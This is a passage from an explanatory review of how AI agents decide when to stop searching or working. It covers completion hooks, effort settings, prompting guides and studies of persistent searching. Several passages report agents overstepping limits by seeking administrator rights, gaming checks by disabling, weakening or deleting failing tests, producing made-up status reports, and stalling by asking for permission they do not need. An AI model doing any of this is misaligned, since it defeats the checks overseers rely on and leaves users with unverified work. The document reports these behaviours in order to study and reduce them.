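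Exact matching also misses agents that fail in varied ways. In one of the runs with a write-protected source folder, a Gemini 3.5 Flash agent had enough evidence of the obstacle by step 5. It then retried the write, tried to gain administrator rights, edited a throwaway copy of the code and disabled the failing test. It stopped only when its 80 steps ran out. Many of these actions were new, so a detector looking for repeats could have let the run continue for a long time.

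A harness can instead look for signs that a search is failing. It might, for example, end a search after five results that the model has judged useless. Chen and colleagues built a monitor that uses rules to recognize evidence of an obstacle and then prompts the model to review what work remains. After the researchers restored the environment, Qwen3-Coder-30B, the model that rarely used the escalation tool, solved 21.8% of tasks with the monitor, compared with 7.6% without it. Such rules only cover obstacles that someone has anticipated.

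### Checks that keep a run going

A completion check can also make a run longer by sending the model back to work when a test fails. Aider, for example, runs the tests and a linter (a program that flags suspect code) after the model edits the code. If either fails, Aider returns the error output to the model, up to a fixed number of rounds.

Claude Code has two kinds of completion check. A stop hook is a script that runs whenever the agent is about to finish, and it can block the agent from stopping and give it a reason to continue. A goal condition is a statement, such as "all tests in the `client` folder pass", that a second model checks after each turn. If the condition doesn't hold, the agent starts another turn. Codex's goal mode also keeps the agent working toward a stated objective.

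These checks address the problem in *GameSWE*, where agents stopped because their own tests had passed. *OPAL* similarly reports that agents whose work fails verification often finish voluntarily, convinced that they have succeeded. But a good check can be slow. The full measurement in *OPAL* takes 10 to 20 minutes, too long to repeat after every edit, so agents can also use a quick one that takes seconds but measures only proof length. A hook that relied on the quick measurement could approve work that fails the full one.

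A completion check that can never pass can keep an agent working indefinitely. For example, a user might want the default timeout changed to 60 seconds and set a stop hook that requires the whole test suite to pass, when one test contacts a server that the agent's sandbox can't reach. The agent changes the line in `client.py`, runs the tests and tries to finish, but the hook blocks it because that test fails. No legitimate edit can make the test pass. The agent rereads files, tries to repair a fault that isn't in the code and tries to finish again, and each step costs more than the last.

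The agent could also satisfy the hook by deleting the test. Chen and colleagues saw blocked agents weaken or skip tests, and every unsafe request they detected came after the agent had enough evidence to recognize the obstacle.

Vague conditions cause similar trouble. A second model checking whether "the code is clean" may never pass the work, because there is always something left to tidy. If that model receives only the conversation, it is checking the agent's account of the work, so it may accept a false claim or reject a true one because the agent didn't show the test output.

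The user or developer can prevent this by giving the agent another way to stop. Aider caps the number of rounds, and a user can write a limit into a goal, such as "or stop after 20 turns". Claude Code passes its stop hooks a flag that shows whether the agent is already continuing because of an earlier block, so the script can let it finish the second time. For the unreachable server, it is probably best for the agent to submit the edit and mark it as unverified, as in Chen and colleagues' basic set-up. The user then gets the new timeout and learns that one test could not run.

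### What a ceiling leaves undecided

A ceiling guarantees that a run won't use more than a known amount of resources. If each look in the timeout question deducts 0.1 points, a limit of five looks caps the deduction at 0.5 points, however badly the agent judges its own progress. The guarantee holds because the limit doesn't depend on what the agent has found. Gao and Peng's percentiles, for example, describe how long a model took across 100 tasks, not the state of any particular run.

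Two agents might each be 70% sure of the answer after five looks. The first has just learned the name of a configuration file that is certain to settle the question, so its next look is worth 0.6. The second has opened five useless files, and by the earlier calculation its next look is worth 0.09, slightly too little to justify taking it. A limit of five looks correctly stops the second agent, but it also stops the first, which loses half a point.

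A warning before the limit, like the one in *OPAL*, gives an agent time to leave its work in a usable state, but it adds no evidence about the timeout. If an agent answers "30 seconds" at 70% confidence because it has one turn left, the user can't tell that answer from one given at 95% confidence unless the agent also reports how sure it is.

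## How prompts, effort settings and visible budgets change exploration

A developer can describe a stopping condition in the prompt, so that the agent stops because of what it has found rather than because it has used up its turns. Many models also have an effort setting, which changes how much work they do before they finish. OpenAI and Anthropic publish guides to both and revise them with nearly every model, because each release explores a little differently. The guides mostly give advice based on what the companies noticed and which wording helped, usually without numbers. The few figures come from the companies' own tests.

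### OpenAI's advice from GPT-5 to GPT-6

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, tended to search too much. OpenAI's *GPT-5 for coding cheatsheet* describes it as "thorough and comprehensive" by default when it gathers context, and advises developers to give it a tool-call budget. A sample prompt in the *GPT 5 prompting guide* lists two signs that the agent can stop searching: it can name the exact content to change, or about 70% of the top search results point to one area of the code. If the signs conflict, the agent may run one more batch of searches and should then proceed.

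These are satisficing rules in Simon's sense, and they can end a search too soon. If the user wants the default timeout changed to 60 seconds, the agent can name the line to change as soon as it opens `client.py`, before it has looked at `settings.py`. The 70% rule is no safer. If eight of the eleven matches for "timeout" were in `client.py`, the first search would satisfy the rule, even though one of the other three could be an override. The extra batch of searches helps only if the agent recognizes that the match in `settings.py` is a conflict.

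According to The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications*, OpenAI's guide also suggested a stricter rule, such as limiting the agent to two tool calls and allowing it to proceed while still uncertain. In the timeout example, the two calls would be the text search and reading `client.py`. The guide also recommended more caution before deleting a file than before searching text, which fits the earlier calculation that a more harmful mistake justifies more exploration.

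Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) warned of the opposite error, saying that the model uses far fewer tokens on easy requests but may end long tasks without a complete solution. It suggests telling the agent to persist by gathering context, planning, implementing and testing without waiting for more prompts, and not to stop at an analysis or a partial fix. OpenAI reports that prompting can change this behaviour but doesn't give rates of early stopping with and without the instruction.

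AI Productivity's *OpenAI Publishes Official Prompt Guidance for GPT-5.4* quotes a more conditional rule, under which the agent should not stop early when another tool call is likely to bring a material improvement. This is close to a value-of-information test, but it ignores the time and compute the call would take. An agent that followed it literally would run a 20-minute test suite as readily as a one-second search if both were likely to bring the same improvement.

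With GPT-5.5, the advice turned back toward restraint. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* introduces retrieval budgets, which it defines as "stopping rules for search". The sample budget is for ordinary question answering, not for coding. It allows one broad search, and another only for one of these reasons:

- The results don't answer the core question.
- A required fact or source is missing.
- The user asked for exhaustive coverage or a comparison.
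- The agent has to read a specific document or piece of code.
- The answer would otherwise contain an important unsupported claim.

Better phrasing and additional examples do not justify another search.

This budget handles the timeout question better than the 70% rule does. The claim that nothing overrides the 30 seconds is important, and `client.py` alone can't support it, so the agent should open `settings.py`. The changelog would only add detail. OpenAI also asks developers to specify what the agent should do when evidence is missing, because a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the answer is no. Wording matters more with this model because, according to OpenAI, it interprets prompts literally and thoroughly.

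GPT-6 Astra can stop too early and too late on the same task. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says it is more likely than its predecessors to ask a question when the reply could change the result, so it sometimes stops where the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption. Unclear guidance in an instruction file can also make it pause. But on small coding tasks, it may run broader tests than the change requires.

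OpenAI offers one prompt for agents that ask too many questions and another for agents that test too much. The first tells the agent to do all the work it already has permission for before asking anything, so that the user has a concrete result to approve. The second tells it to run the required checks, then broaden or repeat them only after new changes, failures or unresolved concerns. A general instruction to be more persistent might reduce the questions but could easily make the excess testing worse.

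### Anthropic's advice from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.2

According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Opus 4.6 explores more at the start of a task than earlier models did, especially at high effort. This often improves the result, but the model may collect extensive context or follow several lines of research without being asked. It may also start subagents (additional agents that each take part of the job) to explore code when one text search would be enough.

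For Opus 4.6, Anthropic recommends replacing blanket instructions with conditional ones. "If in doubt, use [tool]" makes the model call the tool too often, while an instruction to use the tool when it would improve the model's understanding lets the model skip it otherwise. To prevent too little exploration, the same page has a sample prompt that requires the agent to open any file the user mentions before answering questions about it. A developer can use both, so that the agent in the timeout example would have to read any file the user named but could skip the changelog.

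Claude Opus 5 verifies its own work without being told to. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that adding instructions to verify causes repeated checks that use tokens without improving the result. Anthropic tells developers to delete such instructions and says this does not reduce quality, but the guide contains no figures.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* contains the most direct stopping instruction in either company's guides: "When you have enough information to act, act." The instruction also tells the model not to rederive facts already established in the conversation or reopen decisions the user has made. Anthropic recommends this instruction to prevent overplanning on ambiguous tasks, and separately notes that Fable 5 can gather more context than routine work needs at higher effort settings.

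The Fable 5 instruction gives the model much more discretion than the GPT-5 rules did. A user can check afterwards whether an agent made two tool calls or named the line to change, but the model itself judges whether it has "enough information". If the model is overconfident, it will follow the instruction and still stop too soon.

Late in a long session, Fable 5 occasionally stops prematurely, either by saying it will run a command and then ending its turn without making the tool call, or by asking for permission it doesn't need. In a harness without an explicit finish signal, either message ends the run. For agents that work unattended, Anthropic suggests reminding the model to reread its last paragraph before finishing and immediately do any work it planned or promised there.

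Another of the Fable 5 instructions is to compare each claim in a progress report with a tool result from the session. In Anthropic's tests, this nearly eliminated made-up status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. It would help less with runs like those in *GameSWE*, where many agents had real results, but from weak checks.

Anthropic's list of differences for the newer Claude Fable 5.2 still includes both kinds of problem. It mentions finishing long tasks, "caution that builds up", and prompts and harnesses designed for earlier models.

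### What an effort setting controls

Hallie, who works on Claude Code, explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) that the effort setting affects how long the model thinks, how many files the agent reads, how much it verifies and how far it goes before returning to the user. At low effort, the agent is more likely to ask for missing context than to use tokens finding it.

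The harness sends the effort level to the model with the prompt but doesn't enforce any of this behavior. The model learned in training how to behave at each level. The level influences how certain the model must be before it treats the task as done. In the earlier formula, higher effort works like a lower penalty per look. With *d* = 0.5, cutting the penalty from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the break-even confidence from 0.9 to 0.98. An agent that is 95% sure of the timeout would answer at the higher penalty but open another file at the lower one.

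An agent should stop early when nothing useful is left to find, even at high effort. Hallie gives the example of a debugging plan with three hypotheses. If the first check finds the bug, Claude will typically drop the other two hypotheses and explain why.

Anthropic's *Effort* calls the effort setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The setting applies to all of the model's output, including tool calls, and at lower levels the model makes fewer calls and combines more operations in each. The levels are low, medium, high, xhigh and max, but the same level can mean different amounts of work on different models. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic recommends starting at high, which already provides most of the gain in capability. At low effort, the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, when it has a long agent prompt.

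OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* defines effort more narrowly, as a control on how many reasoning tokens the model produces before it responds. In practice, the setting also affects searching. The *GPT 5 prompting guide* recommends lower effort to reduce the depth of exploration, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends the max setting for demanding tasks that need more exploration and verification.

Some of the effects on score and cost have been measured. Martin, in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (2026), reports results for two Claude models at the lowest and highest settings:

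| Model and test | Low effort | Max effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, the 50 hardest tasks in the coding benchmark FrontierCode | 11.5%, $5.35 per task | 30.9%, $19.00 per task |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions, no tools) | about 53%, $0.30 per question | about 61%, $2.23 per question |

On the coding tasks, higher effort multiplied the score by 2.7 and the cost by about 3.5, so an agent set to low effort would have scored much lower. On the exam, most of the gain came before the last step, to max effort. That step added about half a point, less than the normal variation between runs, and raised the cost by 46%, or about 70 cents a question. Per point, it cost roughly eight times as much as the earlier increases.

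These results don't show how the extra money was spent. The exam involved no searching, and on the coding tasks the money could have gone to reading files, testing or thinking. The claim that effort changes the number of files read therefore rests on Anthropic's description of its own models, although the company is in a good position to know.

Martin describes errors from setting effort too low and too high. If it is too low, the agent may answer from the first search result when the third would have corrected it. If it is too high, the agent deliberates longer than the task warrants, which can also make the answer worse. Martin writes that deliberation "only helps while there's still evidence to find". In the formula, more effort can make a look seem less burdensome, but it cannot raise *d* when the remaining files contain nothing relevant.

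When an agent gives a wrong answer, Hallie suggests raising the effort setting if it skipped a file or didn't run the tests, and switching to a more capable model if it had all the relevant context, clearly tried and was still wrong. In the timeout example, an agent that never opened `settings.py` needs a higher effort setting, while one that read the file and misunderstood the override needs a more capable model.

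An instruction in the prompt can't always replace the effort setting. In Anthropic's tests, telling Fable 5.2 to answer directly without deliberating did not stop it from thinking at medium effort or above, so the company advises lowering the effort instead. Those tests were about thinking, and an instruction about tool calls might work better.

### Old instructions in new models

A prompt that makes one model thorough enough can make its successor search too much. The Decoder reports that when Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, tested GPT-5, prompts that had worked well with earlier models triggered too many tool calls. PromptHub's *How to get better outputs from GPT-5* adds that many of these calls were repetitive searches. Cursor removed the prefix `maximize_` from a label in its prompt and softened the wording about thoroughness. GPT-5 then became better at deciding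 when to search and when to rely on its internal knowledge. The accounts don't give the number of tool calls before or after the change, so they show that such wording can matter but not how much.

Martin reports a more systematic test, on a customer support benchmark rather than a coding one. The test began with a clean prompt and added one outdated feature at a time: "be maximally thorough", "verify twice", a compulsory six-step procedure, a written reasoning scratchpad, two contradictory refund rules, and a retired thinking setting. The thoroughness instruction led Claude Opus 5 to run dozens of unneeded knowledge base searches. The instruction to verify twice made it look up the order a second time on every refund.

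The costs and scores are averages over the six prompts, comparing Opus 4.8 with the newer Opus 5.5. Changing only the model cut the cost by about 18%, because input and cached text cost less with Opus 5.5. An automatic audit that removed the outdated features saved another 9% and raised accuracy by about two percentage points. Martin attributes the accuracy gain to the thinking setting, the refund rules and the scratchpad, so the evidence against the thoroughness instruction is that it wastes work, not that it lowers accuracy. The averages don't show how much of the 9% saving is due to that instruction.

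Two larger cuts involved coding agents. OpenAI reports that leaner system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model) raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal runs and reduced total tokens by 41–66%. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes removing over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on the company's coding evaluations.

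Neither result shows that the agents explored less. The model processes the opening prompt again at every step, so a shorter prompt saves tokens even if the agent takes the same actions. In a 20-step run that adds 1,000 tokens per step, cutting the opening prompt from 10,000 tokens to 4,000 reduces total input by 31%, from 390,000 tokens to 270,000. Both companies also removed many kinds of instruction at once. OpenAI calls its ranges directional and advises developers to remove one group of instructions at a time and rerun the same tests.

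The guides disagree somewhat about whether to tell a model to verify its work. Martin lists "double-check your work" among the phrases that waste tokens on frontier models generally. For models other than Opus 5, Anthropic recommends asking Claude to verify its answer against stated criteria, especially in coding and mathematics. It also recommends regular checks by subagents that start with a fresh context during long runs with Fable 5.

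One way to reconcile this advice is to ask whether the check can reveal anything new. Rereading `settings.py` with the same agent has a very low *d*. A test that sends a request and measures when it times out could expose a mistake that rereading would not catch, and a fresh reader might notice an override that the first agent misread. A developer updating an old prompt would probably do better to name the check that matters than to delete every mention of verification.

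### Why a visible countdown can cut work short

Some harnesses show the model how many tokens remain in its context window or budget. Anthropic reports that in very long sessions, Fable 5 occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to summarize and hand over, or cuts back its own work. A visible countdown is the most common trigger, so Anthropic advises developers to hide the number where they can. Its guide describes the problem as rare but gives no frequency.

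A likely explanation is that the model treats the countdown as a deadline. Suppose an agent has 20,000 tokens left and the test suite may print 15,000. If the run ends at zero, the agent should consider skipping the tests to leave room for its final answer. But if the harness compacts the history and the run continues, skipping the tests saves tokens unnecessarily and leaves the submitted change unverified. The countdown looks the same in both cases, so the prompt has to specify which applies.

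Anthropic therefore recommends telling Claude if the harness will compact its context. Without that information, Claude may start to wrap up as it approaches the context limit. In its sample prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that work can continue after compaction, that it should not stop early over token concerns, and that it should save its progress before the context refreshes.

The same reaction is useful when the budget is real. Anthropic offers task budgets, which give the model an advisory number of tokens for a whole run. Hallie describes them as guidance that the model is trained to follow by trying to finish near the limit, whereas a hard ceiling on output cuts the model off mid-response. A task budget can change the work well before it runs out, as the time limits in *OWE-Bench* did.

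If a harness has to display a countdown, Anthropic suggests adding a reassurance that the model has ample context left and should continue. The reassurance has to be true, because if the window is nearly full and the harness has no compaction, an agent that acts on it may start another long test run and fill the window before reporting what it has found.

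## Why agents keep searching after judging their results useless

An agent can search too long because it mistakes useless results for useful ones. It can also recognize that the results are useless and search anyway, in which case better judgment of the results would not help. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by recording how agents judged each result and, separately, what they did next. The agents answered factual questions, not coding tasks, but this setup let the researchers control exactly when the search tool worked.

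### A search tool that fails on schedule

Most of the questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark in which each answer depends on facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. For each question, the agent could search ten paragraphs, including those two. It could search for an article, look up a keyword in the open article, or finish with an answer. It could take up to eight actions, including the answer, which left room for several failed searches.

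To simulate a failure, the researchers replaced the real result with a paragraph from another question's collection. The agent got no error message, only text that didn't help. There were six patterns of failure:

- The tool always works.
- The tool never works.
- The tool fails once, twice or three times and then recovers (three separate patterns).
- The tool works for two results and then fails for good.

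As with Chen and colleagues' obstacles, no fixed amount of persistence suits all six.

Before each action after the first, the researchers copied the conversation, asked in the copy whether the last result had been useful, recorded the one-word reply, and deleted the copy. The working agent never saw the question, so asking it could not change the agent's behavior.

The study covered seven agents. Four were open models from the Qwen and Llama families, three with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. The others were Claude Haiku 4.5, the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, and Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically to use a search engine.

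### Recognizing a failure and searching on

Every agent whose judgments the researchers recorded called 97–100% of the failing tool's results useless. The next table covers questions on which the tool never worked and the agent called five results in a row useless. It leaves out Sonnet 5 because most of that model's judgments were missing from the saved data.

| Agent | Questions with five "useless" judgments in a row | Questions it then answered |
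|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 282 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 |
| Search-R1 | 165 | 29 |

Five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of these questions. Otherwise they searched until their actions ran out.

Haiku could often have answered correctly without searching further. When the harness made it answer after the fifth useless result, it was right on 114 of the 284 questions. On one of these questions, it recalled at step 6, without the tool's help, that someone named Barlow was in a band, but kept searching. The three smallest models were right 15–17% of the time when made to answer after the fifth useless result, and at most 7% of the time when they continued.

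These numbers show that continuing was useless, but not that guessing was the best way to stop. The experiment scores both wrong and missing answers as 0, so guessing can't lower the score. In the timeout example, a wrong answer scored −1. Under that rule, if Haiku's other 170 forced answers were all wrong, it would score 114 − 170 = −56 by guessing and 0 by always abstaining.

### Comparing stops at the same step

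When an agent does stop, it is hard to tell why. Suppose an agent always answers at its sixth action. If the tool has failed from the start, the agent will have seen five useless results by then, and it will look as if it stopped because of them.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compared stops at the same step after different evidence. After four results, for example, an agent might have one of these histories:

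- **All useless:** useless, useless, useless, useless
- **Mixed:** useless, useful, useless, useless

The latest result is useless in both, but the run of useless results is longer in the first. An agent that adds up its evidence, as in Wald's test, should be more likely to give up on the tool there. The time-matched contrast measures the difference:

Δ = P(answer | every result so far judged useless) − P(answer | latest result judged useless, an earlier one judged useful)

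The researchers computed Δ separately after three, four, five and six results and took a weighted average. They left out the last action, when any agent has a reason to answer. An agent that answers 30% of the time after the first history and 10% after the second has a Δ of +0.20. An agent that decides when to stop based only on how many results it has seen has a Δ of zero.

Tests on simulated agents confirmed that the contrast, Δ, works. An agent that stopped after five useless judgments in a row had a Δ of +0.38, while one that always stopped at its sixth action, regardless of its judgments, had a Δ of zero. The second agent scored +0.50 on a simpler measure the researchers had first planned to use, the rate of answering after four or five failures minus the rate after one or two.

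For the four open models working unaided, Δ ranged from −0.11 to −0.02. A negative value doesn't prove that they ignored the useless results, because an agent that has found something useful has a good reason to answer. In a regression that allowed for earlier useful results, each additional useless judgment lowered the three smallest models' chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points, when it should have raised that chance.

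### Misjudgment, false hope and free searches

Most agents did not call every result useless, though doing so could have scored 97–100% on a failing tool. When a search first returned one of the two paragraphs the question depended on, the models called it useful 77–98% of the time, except for Qwen2.5-7B, which did so 57% of the time. The open models' written reasoning also matched their one-word replies at 87–96% of the decision points where the reasoning included a judgment. Misjudgment therefore can't explain most of the searching.

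The agents might have known that the results were useless but expected later ones to be better. To test this, the researchers asked copies of the three smallest models to estimate the probability that the agent would succeed if it continued and the probability that it would be right if it answered now. Qwen3-8B did overestimate the value of continuing, which may explain part of its behavior. This doesn't explain the other two models, which usually kept searching even when their own estimates favored answering. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of 595 such points, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443. The researchers did not run this test on the larger models.

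A third possibility is that the agents had no reason to stop. The basic prompt mentioned neither the limit of eight actions nor the fact that a missing answer counted as wrong. When another look has no penalty, continuing can be the best policy, as in the timeout example. We therefore can't conclude from the unaided runs alone that the agents acted unreasonably. The researchers then changed the prompt.

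### Telling the agents more

The table shows each model's success rate, averaged over the six failure patterns, followed by its Δ. The last two rows are for a rule the harness enforces.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 19.2%, −0.11 | 26.3%, −0.02 | 44.8%, −0.06 | 50.9%, −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | 21.3%, −0.16 | 26.9%, −0.19 | 42.3%, −0.32 | 51.7%, +0.01 |
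| Stated budget | 32.8%, −0.18 | 31.2%, −0.10 | 46.4%, −0.20 | 58.1%, 0.00 |
| Stated price per call | 32.6%, −0.18 | 31.7%, −0.17 | 45.8%, −0.19 | 57.5%, +0.09 |
| Stated stopping rule | 20.6%, −0.31 | 26.7%, +0.09 | 43.9%, −0.18 | 52.6%, +0.08 |
| Running count | 36.0%, −0.24 | 26.6%, −0.14 | 42.6%, −0.15 | not run |
| Enforced rule | 23.7%, +0.33 | 32.8%, +0.37 | 47.4%, +0.33 | 57.2%, +0.33 |
| Enforced rule and stated budget | 37.5%, +0.21 | 33.7%, +0.27 | 47.8%, +0.20 | 57.8%, +0.19 |

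One prompt allowed the agent to answer from its own knowledge if the search results didn't help. It hardly changed the behavior of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, but without regard to the evidence. When the search tool was set to recover after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of the questions before seeing any real result.

Another prompt stated the eight-action limit, added a countdown, and warned that a missing answer counted as wrong. Success rose for all four models. But with a tool that never worked, the three smallest gave 51–79% of their answers on the last action. They stopped because they were running out of actions, rather than because the tool was failing.

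The researchers then introduced a stated penalty of 0.05 points per search or lookup, compared with 1 point for a right answer. The three smallest models still stopped only at the deadline, while Qwen3-32B based its decision to stop partly on the evidence.

Continuing to search after several useless results may be reasonable. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, one more look raises the expected score by (1 − *q*)*d*, where *q* is the chance that answering now would be right and *d* is the chance that the next look supplies the answer. If a look deducts 0.05 from the score, a small model that would be right 16% of the time if it answered now should take one as long as *d* is above about 0.06. The agent in the timeout example that began with no idea how informative its source was would still estimate *d* at 1/7, or about 0.14, after five useless results. The case for continuing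 is weaker when a question needs two good results, but the agent couldn't tell from the prompt that the tool either recovers within three failures or never does. A patient agent could reasonably search until its last action and then answer. Its Δ would be zero, because the contrast can't detect a stopping threshold that lies beyond the action budget.

The prompt told the agents to stop consulting the knowledge base after five useless results in a row and answer from memory. With this rule, the agents did not have to estimate when to stop, so failure to follow it is better evidence of a fault. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed the rule. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early regardless of how they had judged the results.

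The **running count** condition tested whether the agents had judged each result correctly but lost count of the useless ones. At every step, the harness added the agent's latest judgment to the conversation, along with how many useless results it had seen in a row. It then asked the agent to weigh continuing against answering, state a decision and act on it. Δ stayed negative. Qwen2.5-7B's success nearly doubled, but only because it stopped early regardless of the count.

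Haiku responded more to prompts than the small models did. On 200 questions, it had scored 51.8% unaided and 61.1% with the enforced rule. The stated rule brought it to 56.1%, and its decisions to stop followed the evidence only partly. The stated price brought it to 66.3%, the best of the four results, although its decisions to stop did not follow the evidence at all. The prompt runs had a small advantage because the harness sent a reminder when a reply was in the wrong format, which it had not done in the earlier runs. Even so, a developer who cares only about right answers and the cost of calls would probably choose the stated price for Haiku.

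The researchers also gave the open models a slower, more expensive backup search that always worked. When the main tool never worked, Qwen3-32B had switched to the backup by its fourth action on 95% of the questions, Qwen3-8B on 73%, Qwen2.5-7B on 49% and Llama-3.1-8B on only 17%. Llama-3.1-8B answered 5% of the questions correctly, against 50% when the main tool worked. Reluctance to answer without evidence therefore does not fully explain the smaller models' persistence, since they often failed to use a tool that could have supplied that evidence.

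### Letting the harness end the search

Under the enforced rule, the harness removes the search tools after the agent judges five results in a row useless, so the agent can only answer. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this guarantees a positive Δ, but it does not guarantee higher success. With a tool that never worked, success rose from 0% to 38% for Haiku, from 3% to 27% for Qwen3-32B, and from 4% or less to 10–15% for the three smallest models.

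Overall, these five models gained less, between 2.6 and 9.7 percentage points, because the rule matters little when the tool works. A stated budget worked about as well as the rule for three of the open models and clearly better for Qwen2.5-7B, which often answers too early. Success alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent stops on evidence or waits for a deadline.

Doubling the budget to 16 actions did distinguish them. These results are for a tool that never worked:

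| Model and condition | Typical (median) answering action | Tool calls per question | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, stated budget | 8 → 16 | 6.8 → 13.4 | 9% → 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, stated budget | 8 → 16 | 7.0 → 14.4 | 6% → 5% |
| Qwen3-8B, stated budget | 8 → 16 | 5.8 → 12.0 | 20% → 18% |
| Qwen3-32B, stated budget | 6 → 7 | 4.6 → 6.7 | 33% → 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, enforced rule | 6 → 6 | 5.1 → 5.2 | 14% → 17% |
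| Qwen3-8B, enforced rule | 6 → 6 | 5.1 → 5.5 | 15% → 16% |

With a stated budget, the small models made about twice as many calls without any benefit. The extra calls would be acceptable if they were free, but users pay for each one. With the enforced rule, the stopping point did not change.

When the researchers ran a control that replaced the agent's judgments with random ones that marked results useless equally often, success was 1.1 to 2.9 points lower, so the timing of the judgments matters. In a second control, a simple program that marked a result useless when it shared less than a quarter of the question's main words did about as well as the agent. Useless results are easy to detect this way when the failing tool returns text on unrelated subjects, but it would be much harder in a repository where every search result contains the word "timeout".

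The harness doesn't have to prompt the agent for the judgments either. Prompting took three to five extra model calls per question, but a program that searched the agent's written reasoning for keywords worked nearly as well for three of the four open models. It failed for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely wrote down any judgments.

The threshold of five suits tools that recover within three failures. When the researchers made the tool recover after five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41% to 20% and Qwen3-32B's from 43% to 29%, because it ended the search just before the tool recovered.

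### Larger models and reasoning

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only unaided agent whose decisions to stop partly followed the evidence. For Claude models without the enforced rule, the researchers based the contrast on when the tool failed rather than on the agent's judgments. Sonnet 5 scored +0.12 on this version. When the tool never worked, it still stopped and answered on 69 of 100 questions. But on the 65 questions where the enforced rule triggered, the unaided model had used up its budget on 29. The rule raised its success with a tool that never worked from 40% to 51%. Across all six patterns, the gain was about two points, which could be chance with 100 questions.

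Sonnet 5's result may be due to its scale or its training. Size alone made little difference among the open models, since Qwen3-32B answered after judging its results useless five times only slightly more often than smaller models in its family did.

Letting Qwen3-32B reason at length before each action made it stop earlier. With a tool that never worked, it answered on 97% of the questions, up from 11%. But it also gave up on tools that were about to recover. When the tool was set to fail twice and then recover, it answered before seeing a real result on 47% of the questions, and its Δ was close to zero. Across the four patterns tested, reasoning raised average success from 46% to 54% when no budget was stated, but lowered it from 58% to 53% when one was.

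Despite its training, Search-R1 behaved inconsistently when its search tool never worked. It answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of the questions and searched to the end on 45%. It also judged 89% of real results useless, so we can't learn much from its judgments about whether it stops based on evidence.

### The inertia account

In *From Inertia to Objectivity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead attribute long searches to what they call inertia bias, an agent's tendency to become less objective about search results after writing the query. They tested this by giving models search results and letting them either open a page or search again. In one version, the conversation showed the model making the search. In the other, the same results appeared as outside reference material.

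Human annotators had agreed that 245 sets of results were irrelevant and that 209 contained a page worth opening. The table gives the share of correct choices:

| Model | Irrelevant results, own search | Irrelevant results, outside material | Relevant results, own search | Relevant results, outside material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68% | 82% | 95% | 92% |
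| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 62% | 98% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 59% | 98% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 25% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen3-max | 26% | 41% | 98% | 97% |

All six models were much worse at rejecting irrelevant results when they had run the search themselves, but slightly better at opening relevant ones. So part of the effect is a greater readiness to open any page, rather than a weaker ability to tell good results from bad.

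The test records only the next tool call, so it can't distinguish a model that mistook irrelevant results for relevant ones from a model that recognized them as irrelevant and opened a page anyway. The researchers report that the model in their own search system kept selecting links it had already recognized as irrelevant. The conversation format could also lead a model to open a page, since that is the usual next step after a search call.

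*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* provides evidence against distorted judgment as the main cause. Its copied conversations included the agent's own searches, so any bias from having written them should have affected the recorded judgments, which were still 97–100% correct. But those judgments were about paragraphs on unrelated subjects, which are easy to dismiss. When the researchers used misleading paragraphs on the question's own topic, the open models called 84–97% of them useless, so inertia may still play a part in harder cases.

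The two experiments also have different criteria for success. An agent should respond to bad results by searching again in the inertia test, but it should eventually stop searching in the failing-tool experiment. A coding agent could be good at replacing a poor search term and still be unable to conclude that the repository doesn't contain the value.

The proposed remedy for inertia is to filter the results with a separate model call that is given the task, the query and the results but not the agent's history. On 50 questions with GPT-4o, the agent averaged 9.8 searches without a filter, 8.9 with an ordinary filter and 7.6 with this isolated one. Removing the isolated filter from the full system lowered its score on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, from 61.8% to 59.4%, a difference of only four questions out of 165. The filter sometimes rejected a page because its summary looked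 irrelevant, even though the answer was further down the page.

### The same gap when deciding whether to use a tool

Models also act against their own judgment earlier, when deciding whether they need a tool at all. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, asked 18 models which tools a task required, then let them do the task freely. On 398 tasks that required none, such as translation and summarizing, GPT-5.5 correctly said it needed no tool but called one anyway in 45% of cases. In another 10%, it wrongly named a tool and then didn't use one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, the figures were 42% and 8%.

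GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, with 10% and 32%. Models with reasoning were generally better at recognizing that they needed no tool, but they often used one anyway. Some of these calls may have been harmless checks, since the benchmark labels the same tasks as needing no tool for every model.

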